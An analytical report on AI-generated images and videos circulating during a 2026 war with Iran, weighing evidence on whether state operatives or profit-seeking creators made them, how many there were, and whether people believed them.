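Platforms and police found other Iranian operations. Meta announced in March that it had removed 294 Instagram accounts, eight Facebook accounts and two Facebook pages. The operators had posed as journalists, commentators and ordinary people, and had befriended American users before introducing political messages, according to The Record's *Iranian influence operation using fake personas to deceive US Instagram users disrupted*. Meta said it had not seen new campaigns connected to the war, but that such operations usually take time to set up.

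Europol, the EU's police agency, acted against the Revolutionary Guards' online network between 13 February and 28 April. Euronews (2026) reports that the material Europol identified from the network included AI-generated propaganda videos that praised the Guards and called for revenge. A video that glorifies soldiers may not be presented as footage of a real event, so an unknown part of this material falls outside the count of fakes.

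People working for Iran probably also made some of the anonymous fakes. The government had the staff, long experience and an obvious motive, and its own outlets published fakes under their own names. Supporting FDD's claim about a majority would require tracing a fair sample of the fakes to their makers and finding that more than half led to the Iranian state. Nobody has published such a study.

Several experts doubted that the state was behind most of the fakes. Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institution, told Tuquero that Iran's covert propaganda is biased but "rarely wholly invented". Mahsa Alimardani, who works on technology at the human rights group Witness, said people who spread the government's story with AI could be sincere sympathisers or contractors. In a 2021 study she co-wrote of more than 9.3 million tweets from Iranian influence operations,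 over 86% of the Arabic tweets received no interactions. Iranian operators may have improved since, but their record does not suggest that the war's most popular fakes were theirs.

### The case for profit

X shares revenue with users whose posts attract many views, likes and comments. Timothy Graham, the Queensland researcher, told the BBC that users need a paid subscription and five million organic impressions in three months to qualify. He estimated that X might pay $8 to $12 per million impressions from verified users, and called viral AI content "basically a money printer" for people in the scheme.

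Graham himself estimates that the X post of the Tel Aviv clip with 3.8 million views would have earned at most $30 to $46, even if every view had come from a verified user. A creator would need many successful posts to make a living. But AI makes each video very cheap to produce, and Victoire Rio of the non-profit What To Fix told the BBC that people can now automate almost the whole process of posting such content on social media. Even a few hundred dollars a month would be worth having in a country with low wages.

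X's head of product, Nikita Bier, went further, saying that "99%" of the accounts spreading AI-generated war videos were trying to exploit the payment scheme. X can see who receives money, so it is better placed than outsiders to judge. But it did not publish its data or answer the BBC's questions about the scheme. It also had reason to prefer a financial explanation, because that made the problem look like one it could solve by changing its payment rules.

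X's 99% and FDD's "majority" could both be correct, because X was describing the accounts that spread the videos and FDD was describing the people who made them. Iranian operatives could have made most of the videos, and thousands of people seeking money could then have copied them. Neither X nor FDD has published evidence showing whether this happened.

#### The operator in Pakistan

Bier also said that X had found "a guy in Pakistan" who was managing 31 hacked accounts that posted AI-generated videos of imaginary Iranian missile strikes on Israel. He or an accomplice had renamed the accounts "Iran War Monitor" or something similar on 27 February, the day before the war, according to Bulut (2026), in *X exposes Pakistan-based operator spreading AI-generated Iranian war propaganda*, an opinion article for the Jewish News Syndicate.

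If X is right, one person in Pakistan controlled 31 inauthentic accounts with matching names and a consistent pro-Iranian message. The accounts would satisfy most definitions of a coordinated campaign, and a researcher who examined only the posts could easily have mistaken them for an Iranian operation.

The evidence for his motive is weaker. Bier implied that it was money by saying X was working to remove the incentive, but he gave no payment records. X's explanation does not rule out that the man supported Iran or that someone had hired him. The timing suggests only that he expected a war, or at least public interest in one.

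Max Lesser, an analyst at FDD, described the same kind of business. He told Tuquero on 18 March that he had observed accounts in India and Pakistan spreading false claims about the war, and that some seemed to make money from it. FDD published its brief about Iranian government networks the next day. Lesser's observation doesn't contradict the brief, but it shows that someone at FDD knew of a commercial source of pro-Iranian content.

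BBC Verify and X established that payments existed and that some people sought them, but not what share of the fakes came from people who wanted money. The case for state direction has the same gap. Most of the views in Cyabra's study were on TikTok, and neither TikTok nor Meta answered when the BBC asked whether they would adopt a policy like X's.

### Two networks with a billion views

Two pro-Iranian networks on X show how hard it is to choose between these explanations. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, examined them in *How pro-Iran networks gained a billion views on war propaganda* (2026), which covers 28 February to 27 March. ISD named the networks BRICS4CLICKS and Verified4War.

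| | BRICS4CLICKS | Verified4War |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts studied | 23 | 18 |
| Views | 772 million | 370 million |
| Likes | 14 million | 1.5 million |
| Reposts from within the network | 82% | 91% |
| Apparent location | West Asia | mostly South or Southeast Asia |

ISD's analysts found the first accounts in X's algorithmic "For You" feed. They noted each account's creation date, how often its name had changed, when it got a blue check mark and where it appeared to be located. They then searched for other accounts that reposted the same material, mapped the connections and looked for identical posts published close together.

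This method favors successful accounts, since X's algorithm was already promoting the ones the analysts saw first. The billion views therefore show how far a few accounts could reach, but not how typical accounts performed. The networks also changed during the study, as X removed accounts and new ones joined.

The evidence of coordination is better than most of what Cyabra published in its 9 March study. Ordinary users who copy a popular clip would not normally take more than four-fifths of their reposts from the same two dozen accounts. That result is partly due to the method, because ISD used reposting to find members of the networks. But other signs don't depend on reposting. Four-fifths of the BRICS4CLICKS accounts changed their usernames after the war began, often to resemble news outlets. All the Verified4War accounts changed theirs in March, and most had got their blue check marks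 in February or March.

#### How much of it was AI-generated

ISD does not say what share of posts or views involved AI. It found AI-generated footage of captured American soldiers, American jets being shot down and damaged Israeli cities, and some of this footage drew millions of views. The most-viewed example for which it gives a number is a video of a missile attack on Tel Aviv, with more than 11 million views, or about 1% of the two networks' total.

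Many of the networks' most successful posts did not use AI-generated footage. The most popular BRICS4CLICKS post, with more than 16 million views, named countries whose ships could pass through the Strait of Hormuz. Verified4War had its greatest success with the false rumour that Netanyahu was dead, which drew more than 43 million views. The accounts also posted about Jeffrey Epstein, the convicted sex offender, and asked users whether they supported Iran. The study's billion views therefore include views of posts without AI-generated fakes.

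#### Whether Iran ran them

ISD does not attribute either network to Iran. Iranian embassies in South Africa and Australia, a Russian diplomat and state media employees shared posts from BRICS4CLICKS, but ISD found no other sign of a link to a government. Embassy staff may repost a stranger's video just because they like the message.

The accounts' locations don't show whether Iran was behind them either. X placed the BRICS4CLICKS accounts in West Asia, where Iran has many allies but plenty of people also support it of their own accord. Most of the Verified4War accounts appeared to be in South or Southeast Asia. ISD warns that users can distort the location and app information with a VPN, a service that routes a connection through another country.

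ISD is also unsure whether the operators wanted money or political influence. All the Verified4War accounts had paid subscriptions, and nearly two-thirds of the BRICS4CLICKS accounts had bought them since February. The average account in each network gained more than 20 million views in a month, so many could probably have met the threshold that Graham described. But a subscription also provides a check mark that makes a false news outlet look more credible, which would be as useful to a propagandist as to a creator who needed the money.

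At Graham's rates, the two networks' 1.14 billion views would have earned at most about $9,100 to $13,700, or $220 to $330 per account if shared equally among 41 accounts. One Verified4War account, "Times of Iran News", had about 40% of its network's views and might have earned up to $1,800. The account's owner had renamed it 69 times since 2021. These sums could plausibly motivate one person with several accounts, but would hardly support a large staff. If investigators found many people working full-time on the networks, they would have reason to look for another source of money.

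### X's rule as a test of motive

On 3 March Bier announced that X would suspend users from revenue sharing for 90 days if they posted AI-generated videos of an armed conflict without disclosing the use of AI. A further violation would lead to a permanent suspension. X would identify violations through Community Notes or metadata and other signals that AI tools leave in a file.

The rule affects only payment, and 404 Media pointed out that users could still post the same videos. Its wording covers only videos, so it would not apply to still images like the one of the burning aircraft carrier. FDD objected that the rule does nothing to deter state-run propaganda accounts.

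FDD's objection suggests a test of the competing explanations. If most posters wanted money, undisclosed AI videos should have become much rarer on X after 3 March, while people who worked for Iran or sincerely supported it should have continued as before. A researcher could compare X with TikTok, which had not announced a similar rule, to allow for changes in public interest in the war. The researcher would also need to count disclosed AI videos, since a paid creator could keep earning by adding a label.

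No published study appears to have made this comparison. The best available evidence comes from ISD, which found that unlabelled AI videos gained millions of views during a month that included more than three weeks under the new rule. The popular Tel Aviv video did carry a label. ISD concluded that X enforced the policy inconsistently, which makes the test harder to interpret because people who still expected payment had little reason to stop.

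X removed many of the accounts in the two networks after ISD collected its data, but ISD could not tell whether X knew the accounts were connected. Bier said that X was getting much faster at finding operations like the one in Pakistan. Neither the removals nor Bier's statement shows that the threat of losing money changed anyone's behaviour.

### OpenAI's report on an Iran-based network

An AI company can sometimes attribute an operation more firmly because it can see how the operators use its product. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes an Iranian operation it calls "Bogus Bylines". The operators used ChatGPT to polish articles by seven invented journalists, write pitches to editors and produce batches of social media comments. The case concerned text, not war images or videos, so it is not evidence of who made the fakes in the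 Times count.

The accounts appeared to originate in Iran, and their users wrote most of their prompts in Persian and connected through VPNs, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). OpenAI could also see the users preparing internal reports. It identified almost 100 published articles under the seven names, dated from July 2025 to October 2026. It could therefore connect the users' work in ChatGPT with the published articles, which researchers who see only public posts can't do.

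Data from other companies supported the finding. One of the invented journalists, "Ervin B. Hoskins", claimed to be an American freelance writer. Al-Monitor's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that Instagram's information placed his account in Iran and that X's showed a connection through its West Asia app. Someone could distort any one of these clues, but it would be much harder to fake the prompts, the location data on two platforms and the link to the published articles all at once.

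The message was also consistent. The comments cast Iran as the victim of an aggressive United States and suggested that Israel was an unreliable ally, according to i24NEWS's *Iran-based network used AI and fake journalists to place articles* (2026). The comments attracted little engagement, but the articles did better because established outlets published them, including one with nearly two million Facebook followers. OpenAI rated the operation's impact four on a six-point scale, The Jerusalem Post reports.

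Despite this evidence, OpenAI did not attribute the operation to the Iranian government. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) explains that the activity looked like the work of a commercial company running a campaign for a client, but OpenAI could not identify the company. If a company did run the campaign, its operators in Iran were spreading a pro-Iranian message for money. The client may have been the government, or a person or organisation that wanted to please it.

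### Evidence that would settle the origin of a fake

An investigator would need to start from the earliest copy of a fake, since the person who made it popular may not have created it. The best evidence would be records from the AI company whose tool produced it. A SynthID watermark points to one of Google's tools but not to the person who used it. Google or another provider might be able to identify the user if it still had the prompt and account details. No company would have such records for a free model that someone ran on a private computer.

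Platforms could add the logins, devices, telephone numbers and payment details behind the account that first published the file. Thirty accounts run from the same device would be good evidence of common control. A location in Iran would be useful too, but millions of people live there, and a person elsewhere can use a VPN to appear to be there. The Farsi character in the Clemson case suggests a Persian keyboard, which exiles and opponents of the government also have.

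Sharing Iran's opinions is much weaker evidence that an account is Iranian. For *Tapping into America's Distaste for Forever Wars*, researchers at the Washington think tank CSIS looked for "likely" Iranian accounts on the social network Bluesky. They drew on earlier research that associated such accounts with anti-Israel, pro-Palestinian and anti-Trump topics. Millions of people sincerely hold those views, so the topics can suggest which accounts to investigate but can't show that Iran runs them.

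To attribute a fake to the Iranian state, an investigator would need evidence linking its maker to an official body. An instruction, a contract or a payment would be the clearest proof, and a credible statement from someone who took part would also help. Timing could be strong evidence if an account published a detailed fake of an Iranian attack before the public could have known about it. An official post containing a fake proves that the government used it. If that post contained the earliest known copy, the case that the government also made the fake would be much stronger.

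Payment records would also be the best evidence of motive. Income from X would support the profit explanation but wouldn't rule out political conviction, because a sincere supporter can accept the money too. The account's other posts might help distinguish the two motives. If its owner had posted fakes for both sides, or moved from one popular subject to the next, profit would be the more likely reason. An owner who kept posting pro-Iranian fakes after losing all payment from X would be more likely to believe in the cause or have another employer.

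## How many fakes there were, and whether it was a record

Nobody knows how many AI-generated fakes circulated in the first two weeks of the war. The Times total of more than 110 is a minimum, because it covers only items its reporters found and judged to be AI-generated. Chopra (2026) reported in *What's real anymore?*, an article for the news agency AFP, that even professional fact-checkers could not keep up with the volume.

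The total would be too high only if the reporters had mistaken enough genuine pictures for fakes to outnumber the fakes they missed. Experts do disagree about individual items. *Iran-Israel AI War Propaganda Is a Warning to the World* (Alimardani and Gregory, 2025) describes a video of a bombed street in Tehran that Iranian state media circulated during the 12-day war of June 2025. Some detectors and specialists found signs of generative AI, but BBC Verify and the forensics researcher Hany Farid found nothing conclusive. Doubtful cases like this might take several items off the newspaper's list, but it probably missed far more fakes than that.

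Independent reporting describes no sampling rule that would let readers estimate the total number of fakes from the 110 the Times counted. If the Times had checked every hundredth war video on TikTok, for example, readers could estimate the number of fake videos on the whole platform. The reporting also doesn't give the number of war videos and pictures the Times examined, so readers can't calculate what share were fake. The 110 fakes would be more than half of 200 videos and pictures, but only about one in 180 if the Times examined 20,000.

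### Estimating a total from two lists

A second, independent list of fakes would allow a rough estimate of the total, based on how many fakes appeared on both lists. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. They catch some fish, mark them and release them, then check how many fish in a second catch are marked.

Suppose one team lists *n*₁ fakes, another lists *n*₂, and *m* items appear on both lists. The first team has then found a share *m*/*n*₂ of the second team's items. If it found the same share of all the fakes in circulation, *n*₁/*N* equals *m*/*n*₂, and the total is

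*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*.

In an invented example, one team lists 110 fakes and another lists 60, with 22 in common. The first team found 22 of the second team's 60, or about 37%. If it also found that share of all the fakes, there were 300. The two lists together contain 148 different items, so both teams missed the other 152. With so few items in common, chance has a large effect on the estimate, and a reasonable range would be about 210 to 380 even if the method's assumptions held.

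Those assumptions are hard to meet, because both teams have to cover the same days and platforms, use the same definition of a fake, and recognise when they have found the same item. If they overlooked half the matches because the copies were cropped or captioned differently, *m* would fall to 11 and the estimate would double to 600.

A more serious problem is that both teams would probably favour viral items. Suppose there were 700 fakes, 100 viral and 600 obscure. The first team finds 50 viral and 60 obscure fakes, and the second finds 40 viral and 20 obscure ones, so the lists again contain 110 and 60 items. On average, 22 items would appear on both lists, 20 of them viral and two obscure. The formula then gives 300 instead of 700, because the large overlap among viral fakes makes the lists look more complete than they are, when the teams have missed most of the obscure ones.

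The estimate is also too low if one team uses the other's work. Dale's list for CNN drew on fakes that Sardarizadeh had identified, so the items they have in common are weak evidence of how many fakes both of them missed. If the teams specialised, with one searching in Farsi and the other in Spanish, they would find few of the same clips, and the formula would give too high a total.

Outsiders cannot do this calculation for the Times count without its list of items. Fact-checking organisations could do it with their own published articles, but no such estimate appears to exist for this war.

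### What European fact-checkers counted

The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded network, publishes monthly figures that give a rough idea of what share of fact-checks concern AI content. The figures come from a questionnaire it sends to fact-checking organisations. EDMO reports that 34 of them published 1,690 fact-checks in March 2026. Of these, 665 (39%) concerned the war and 338 (20%) concerned content made or manipulated with AI. The AI share was three percentage points higher than in February but only equalled the record set in January, before the war began.

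EDMO doesn't report how many of the 338 were about the war, but some were not. During Hungary's election campaign, for instance, AI-generated images exaggerated the size of a government seizure of Ukrainian cash and gold. AI would have featured in at most 51% of the 665 war fact-checks, and only if all 338 had been about the war. It is more realistic to assume that AI's share of the fact-checks on other subjects stayed at February's 17%. In that case, about 174 of the 338 would be about other subjects and 164 about the war, or 25% of the war fact-checks.

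EDMO counts articles, so a clip that a dozen organisations debunk for readers in their own countries adds a dozen to its total.

Fact-checkers also have limited time and choose which subjects to cover. The organisations published an average of 48 fact-checks each in June 2025 and 50 in March 2026, although there was far more war in March 2026. They evidently covered the war by dropping other subjects. If the number of fakes had doubled again, EDMO's total might hardly have changed.

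The share of fact-checks that involved AI stayed fairly high even after fact-checkers had mostly moved on from the war. According to EDMO's *FIFA World Cup 2026* (2026), only 18 of 1,361 fact-checks in June 2026 were about Iran, but 210 (15%) involved AI. The share had been about 11% in May, and EDMO thinks AI-generated videos of football fans probably caused the increase. The lower share in May suggests that the war may have raised the share in March, but a high share in a given month is not by itself a sign of war.

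### What people flagged on X

Brookings measured how often users mentioned AI in X's Community Notes. X publishes every note users write, including the large majority that never appear under a post, so anyone can calculate the share that mention AI. Brookings found more than 5,000 notes mentioning AI since the start of the war, the highest level since generative AI became widely available. Such notes had made up 7–8% of all notes for two months, compared with 1.5% around the 2024 US election.

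The 5,000 notes do not correspond to 5,000 fakes about the war. The search terms that Brookings lists are all about AI and none are about Iran, so the total may include notes on other subjects. Several users can also write notes on the same post. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) analysed more than 150,000 pairs of notes and posts from before the war and found an average of 1.8 notes per post with an AI-generated image and 1.6 per post with an AI-generated video. At those rates, 5,000 notes would cover about 3,000 posts, and many of those posts could contain the same few clips.

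The search terms could make the count too high or too low. They include "bot" and "bots", so a note about a suspected bot account can add to the total even if the post has no picture. "Palm" and "bard" are on the list because Google gave those names to AI models, but they are also ordinary words. The list omits Grok and the video generators Sora and Veo. All the terms are English, so the search could miss a Spanish or French note that uses "IA" for AI.

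Chrysidis and colleagues found that about 39% of the notes on AI-generated images, and 47% of those on AI-generated videos, did not mention AI, so a keyword search would miss them. Among notes on edited or miscaptioned material, 2–3% did mention it. In their collection of images, 16% of which were AI-generated, a keyword search with those error rates would have flagged about 12%. The share of AI-generated images it would miss may be larger, because the researchers used keywords to help decide which images were AI-generated.

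If AI-generated images were rare, such a search would overstate their share. If only 1% of images were AI-generated, it would flag about 3%, mostly by mistake. Brookings searched all notes, not only those on images, so these rates do not apply directly. But its 1.5% figure for 2024 could well include a larger share of false matches than its 7–8% figure for 2026, in which case the real increase was more than fivefold.

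Chrysidis and colleagues found that users increasingly cite chatbots as evidence in their notes, which could have the opposite effect. A note that relies on ChatGPT to identify an old photograph would match Brookings' search terms even though the photograph is real. Users can also be wrong when they call something AI-generated, and Brookings warns that a note mentioning AI does not mean anyone used AI.

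Despite these faults, the Brookings data are useful for following a trend, because the same search covers every month. Notes mentioning AI had already surged before the war, first after the terrorist attack at Bondi Beach in Australia and again after violence connected with immigration enforcement in Minnesota. Chrysidis and colleagues, whose data end in January 2026, found a steady increase in notes on AI-generated material, with jumps after the public releases of Sora 2 and Veo 3.1. AI-generated fakes of all kinds were therefore already becoming more common when the war began, probably because the tools had improved.

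### How much of the false material used AI

Several organisations published figures on AI's share of the false claims they examined. In Bangladesh, The Daily Star's *AI fakes and recycled footage fuel disinformation surge* documented 64 false Facebook posts about the war from its first week, 22 of which it identified as AI-generated. The Quint's *How AI Is Reshaping the Future of Warfare* reports that nearly half the claims its Indian fact-checkers had examined by the war's 26th day came with AI-generated visuals. The *Monthly Fact Check Intelligence Report* (2026), from the website of the detector ImageWhisperer, covers a worldwide sample of 943 claims on all subjects.

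| Source | What it examined | Share involving AI |
|---|---|---|
| The Quint | its own fact-checks on the war | nearly 50% |
| The Daily Star | 64 false Facebook posts on the war | 34% |
| Chopra | more than 500 AFP fact-checks on the war | 20–25% |
| ImageWhisperer | 943 fact-checked claims on all subjects | 33% |
| EDMO | 1,690 fact-checks on all subjects | 20% |
| Brookings | all Community Notes on X | 7–8% |

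The figures differ too much for an average to be useful, partly because the organisations examined different things. Many Community Notes deal with written claims, advertisements or opinions, which don't involve AI-generated pictures. The three figures for the war range from a fifth to a half, and differences in local audiences may explain some of that range. For example, The Quint debunked deepfakes of Indian politicians and generals, which a European fact-checker would have little reason to cover.

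In every sample except The Quint's, most of the material did not involve AI. The non-AI share in The Quint's sample was just under half. ImageWhisperer lists old media in a new context as the most common type of claim in March.

In ImageWhisperer's sample, AI's share of fact-checked claims fell from about 35% to 31% when the war started. According to its *Bi-weekly Fact Check Intelligence Report* (2026), the total number of claims rose 38% in the first half of March, from 366 to 504, while the number involving AI rose only 19%, to 154. This may be because old footage is available immediately, while makers of AI fakes need a little time to respond to events. AI's share recovered to about 36% in the second half of the month, and Marchl and colleagues at NewsGuard also noticed a shift from misrepresented footage to AI-generated imagery as the war went on. But ImageWhisperer's sample covers all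 subjects, and it is unclear how the website selected the claims.

### The claim of a record

On 4 March, the fifth day of the war, Shayan Sardarizadeh of BBC Verify said that it "might have already broken the record" for the number of AI-generated images and videos to go viral during a conflict, according to the EBU article. His claim is about the number of viral items, so it could be true even if AI's share of false material had fallen.

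Marc Owen Jones, who studies disinformation at Northwestern University in Qatar, told Euronews that dramatic videos and images were "flooding social media feeds" and misleading millions of people. He did not compare the war with earlier ones in that remark. *AI fakes about Iran-US war swirl on X despite policy crackdown* (2026), an AFP report published by Arab News on 16 March, cites researchers as saying that the AI-generated visuals dwarfed those of all previous conflicts. EDMO also called the flood of AI videos unprecedented, but it did so before it had its figures for March.

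These judgements come from people who look at false material every day, and their agreement carries some weight. But they see many of the same viral posts and read one another's work, so their judgements are not fully independent. None of them cites a count of viral AI-generated fakes from an earlier war for comparison. Such a count would need a threshold for "viral", which could be 100,000 views or ten million.

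Experts had also called the previous war between Israel and Iran, eight months earlier, a turning point. *The First AI War*, by Factnameh, an Iranian fact-checking organisation based in Canada, describes the fighting of June 2025 as the first major conflict in which AI-generated disinformation was used at scale. Alimardani and Gregory said such content spread at an unprecedented pace. Both descriptions may have been right at the time, and the 2026 war may still have surpassed the 2025 one.

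### The comparison with June 2025

EDMO's two sets of figures are the most comparable, because both come from the same kind of questionnaire and many of the same organisations replied both times. The earlier set is from EDMO's *Israel-Iran War* (2025).

| | June 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations | 31 | 34 |
| All fact-checks | 1,502 | 1,690 |
| On the war with Iran | 212 (14%) | 665 (39%) |
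| On AI content, any subject | 147 (10%) | 338 (20%) |

The number of fact-checks on AI content more than doubled, and so did the average per organisation, from about five to ten. The AI share of 10% in June 2025 had been a record at the time. These figures suggest that European fact-checkers dealt with more AI-generated material in March 2026 than during the earlier war. Not all of the increase came from the 2026 war, though, because the AI share had already reached 20% by January, before the war began.

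A large part of the threefold rise in war fact-checks is due to the longer war. The 2025 war lasted 12 days, whereas the new one continued throughout March. Dividing the fact-checks by the days of fighting gives about 18 a day in June 2025 and 21 a day in March 2026, an increase of only a fifth. That probably understates the difference, since fact-checkers kept writing about the first war after the ceasefire. Dividing by all 18 days from 13 to 30 June instead lowers the earlier rate to 12 a day and raises the increase to about 80%.

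EDMO's figures also don't establish that AI played a larger part in the false material about the second war. If every AI fact-check had concerned the war, AI's share of the war fact-checks would have been 69% in June 2025 and 51% in March 2026. The true shares were lower, but EDMO does not publish how many fact-checks concerned both AI and the war, which is needed to work out which share was higher.

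The Israel Internet Association (ISOC-IL) analysed 592 fact-checks by 50 organisations for *Ballistic Fakes*, a more detailed study of the earlier war. According to The Jerusalem Post, about a fifth of the false content was AI-generated, while more than 70% used real material out of context. AFP's share for 2026, between a fifth and a quarter, is barely higher. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the Israeli study combines many organisations and the mix of languages and countries may differ.

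AFP's output grew. The Israeli researchers included 64 AFP fact-checks from the 12-day war, about five a day. In 2026 the agency published more than 500 in about 33 days, or about 15 a day. AFP may count translations that the researchers would have merged, so the real increase could be smaller. Chopra says the rate was higher than in any previous crisis of this kind. This suggests that the war produced more false material of every kind, and that AI made up about the same share of it as in 2025.

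Indian figures suggest a larger change. BOOM's *Iran-Israel Conflict Drives Misinformation Surge In June 2025* (2025) counted 32 fact-checks on the earlier war, 75% of which involved recycled or misattributed videos. Nearly half of BOOM's 15 AI-related fact-checks that month concerned the war, so AI featured in about a fifth of the 32. The Quint's figure for 2026, nearly 50%, is more than twice as high, but the two organisations choose their own subjects and may define AI content differently. BOOM's figure for March 2026 would be a much better comparison. Swasti Chatterjee, an editor at BOOM, told ThePrint that AI-generated visuals had "practically overwhelmed us", but gave no figure.

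The 2026 war very probably set a record for the number of AI-generated fakes, at least over its first month. It was longer than the 2025 war, involved more countries and came after the tools had improved. There is much weaker evidence that AI fakes accounted for a record share of the war's false material, or that they appeared at a far higher daily rate.

### Ukraine and Gaza

Comparisons with Ukraine and Gaza rely more on memory than on counts. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the public did not yet have easy access to realistic image generators. Image generators were common by the time Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, but convincing AI video was not. Alimardani and Gregory wrote in July 2025 that realistic AI video with matching sound had existed for only a few months.

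People who covered earlier wars mostly remember kinds of deception other than AI-generated fakes. Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes* reports that false material early in the Israel-Hamas war relied more on recycled or miscaptioned footage. The Quint's fact-checkers, who also worked on Ukraine and Gaza, noticed fewer old clips in 2026. These accounts are probably not all wrong. But few people could make realistic fakes during the earlier wars, so the previous record was low, and breaking it would reflect changes in technology more than anything specific to Iran.

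Whether the number of fakes was a record also depends on the periods compared. The war in Ukraine has lasted more than four years, and people now make AI-generated fakes about it too. Its total could be higher than that of the first weeks of the Iran war, even though its own first weeks produced very few. A fair comparison would cover either the same number of days after each war began or the same calendar month. Using the same month would at least ensure that the same AI tools were available in both cases.

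The choice of unit could also change the ranking. In May 2024, after an Israeli airstrike on the city of Rafah, users shared an AI-generated image of a tent camp with the slogan "All Eyes on Rafah" more than 47 million times, according to Alimardani and Gregory. That image alone might put Gaza near the top of a ranking of wars by how often people shared AI-generated images. But it does not belong in a count of fakes, because it was an obviously artificial campaign image.

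### The search for a systematic sample

A researcher could avoid many of these problems by sampling war content first and then looking for fakes in it. No study published by early December 2026 appears to have done this for AI-generated images and videos of the war. Some studies collected posts on a large scale, but for other purposes.

Mehmetcik (2026), in *Elite Proxies, Algorithmic Bottlenecks, and Multi-Platform Information Cascades*, gathered 9,891 posts from X and Bluesky between 28 February and 26 May to study how people responded to President Trump's statements about the war. He analysed their text, not their pictures. Of the 1,386 posts from X, 793 had identical text, mostly because users had reposted one influential account. A single popular video could dominate a sample of war footage in the same way.

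CSIS researchers collected Bluesky posts from 28 February to 31 March, but only from accounts they had selected for suspicious behaviour. A high share of AI-generated images in those posts would therefore be weak evidence about Bluesky as a whole. Cyabra's study of pro-Iranian content has the same limitation.

*AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), an earlier study of TikTok, offers a better model. It recorded how many of the top 30 search results for selected hashtags in three countries contained AI-generated imagery, which made it possible to calculate a share. That share varied widely. In one round in Poland, more than 53% of the results for #pope and its Polish translation contained AI imagery, while the same hashtag and its Spanish translation produced none in Spain.

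For the Iran war, a team could have searched TikTok several times a day for a fixed set of hashtags in English, Farsi, Arabic, Hebrew and Spanish, saved the top results and checked every one. The team could then have calculated what share of a known number of posts were AI-generated. It would still have made some errors in identifying AI, and search results differ from what TikTok recommends in people's feeds. Such a study would be hard to do now because search results change and many of the original posts are gone.

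A partial test is still possible on X. Chrysidis and colleagues designed their system to take in each new release of Community Notes, and their data already cover October 2023 and June 2025. If they added March 2026 and selected the notes about each war, they could use the same method to compare the start of the Gaza war with both wars against Iran. Their data exclude deleted posts and depend on which posts users chose to annotate, so the result would compare what people flagged on X and would not give a total for any of the wars.

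## Whether people believed the fakes, and real images called fake

The record number of fakes did not necessarily cause record harm. The argument that hundreds of millions of views mean great harm assumes that people saw the fakes, took them for real, changed a belief because of them, and acted on the new belief. Some people drop out at every step. For example, if a million people saw a clip, half of them thought it was real, one in twenty of those changed their mind about the war, and one in fifty of those acted on the change, the clip would have affected the actions of 500 people.

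Those fractions are invented. Neither the newspaper's count nor the studies by Cyabra, NewsGuard and ISD measured the real fractions, and there appears to be no reliable figure for how many people believed the war's fakes. The evidence on belief comes from tests on other material, individual cases and experts' impressions.

### From seeing a fake to acting on it

Millions of people very probably saw at least one of the fakes, but it is less certain whether they believed them. In the three tests of human viewers from 2025 and 2026, people recognised only 45% to 60% of AI-generated clips. The participants had to decide whether each clip was fake, so they were probably warier than someone scrolling through X during a war. But people on X also see captions, replies and news reports, which can help or mislead them. None of the tests measured reactions to this war's fakes, or whether a clip changed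 anyone's opinion.

Some public figures shared fakes. Zarah Sultana, a British member of parliament, shared a picture of people leaning over body bags that supposedly showed parents burying children after the attack on the school in Minab. Siwei Lyu, a digital forensics researcher at the University at Buffalo, told Full Fact that AI had generated it. He pointed to identical portraits on several burial shrouds and to faces that were only smears. The account that posted the earliest copy Full Fact found said it had shared the picture "symbolically".

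The picture was fake but the attack was real, so anyone who believed the picture was still right that schoolchildren had died. Someone who believes a fake of the USS Abraham Lincoln sinking is wrong about the war itself. A survey that measured only whether people thought a picture was genuine would count the two mistakes as equal.

There is little evidence that fakes changed what people believed about the war. In *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*, Alimardani and Rigot (2026) instead describe disbelief in real deaths during the 12-day war of June 2025. They write that part of Iran's population did not believe the strikes were killing civilians, and assumed the government was exaggerating or inventing the deaths until they saw the consequences themselves. Alimardani and Rigot give no figures, and they blame decades of official lies more than AI.

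They also identify the most direct way a fake could lead to deaths. In June 2025, AI-generated emergency alerts and imitations of official messages circulated alongside Israel's evacuation warnings, which were often vague or arrived in the middle of the night. Someone in Tehran who mistook a real warning for a fake might have stayed in a building that was about to be hit. It is unknown whether anyone died this way.

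### The case that the fakes changed little

interface's *Handelsblatt*, a think tank's summary of an article in the German business newspaper, reports the doubts of its cybersecurity lead, Sven Herpig. He cautions against overestimating AI's strategic weight, because it spreads propaganda quickly but mostly affects what the public perceives, not the military situation. He still sees two dangers. One is a sudden market reaction, like the flash crash after a fake image of smoke over the Pentagon, and the other is that confusion about the war could radicalise groups inside Germany.

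A broader sceptical argument is that a small part of the public sees most of the false material, and that it persuades few of them. People who follow a feed of Iranian victories probably wanted Iran to win already, so another fake victory does little to change their views. This is plausible for followers of the two networks that ISD studied, but not for the networks' whole audience, since X's "For You" feed also shows posts to people who do not follow the accounts that wrote them.

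Those who worry about the fakes can reply that even a small effect matters when the audience is large. A clip that persuades one viewer in a thousand will persuade 10,000 people if ten million watch it. Some viewers also matter much more than others, because an editor who accepts a fake can publish it to a national readership. And a fake can do damage without persuading anyone, if it makes people doubt real pictures. Alimardani and Rigot argue that a fake only has to create an "interval of doubt", because the correction arrives after the first wave of disbelief has spread.

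The sceptics are probably right that few people changed sides because of a video. But their argument doesn't cover editors or people who stop trusting genuine evidence, and there are documented cases involving both groups.

### SalamPix

The pictures from the Iranian agency SalamPix that Der Spiegel removed had reached the German databases dpa Picture Alliance, ddp and Imago through Abaca Press. The Decoder's *Iranian propaganda images made with AI end up in major German media* names nine other affected outlets, including Die Zeit, Süddeutsche Zeitung, the broadcaster WDR and DW.

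According to Kaptur's *A question of trust*, an article on a site about the picture industry, the Belgian agency Belga first raised doubts about SalamPix, and the Dutch agency ANP then ran its own metadata and forensic checks. ANP found several signs that pictures were not authentic and blocked all of the supplier's images, about 1,000. It also warned the broadcaster RTL Nieuws, which had used three of them.

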